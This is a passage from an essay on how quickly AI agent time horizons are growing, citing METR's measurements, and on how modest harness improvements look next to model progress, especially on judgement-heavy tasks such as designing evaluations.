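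Progress since then has been fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. At that rate, horizons grow eightfold in a year. A harness that doubled a model's horizon would therefore give the same gain as waiting about four months for better models. That gain may be well worth having, especially since the next model could use the same harness, but it is small compared with a year's progress.

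The pace also limits what we can learn from the older experiments. A harness test from a year ago used models whose horizons were perhaps an eighth of today's. If those models were on the rising part of the curve in the invented table, current models may already be on the falling part for the same tasks.

Progress has been less impressive on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Harnesses are also weak on such tasks. Mingbird can require a file to exist before it stops, and a booking agent's harness can block a purchase that exceeds the budget, but neither has a rule for recognizing a useful evaluation.
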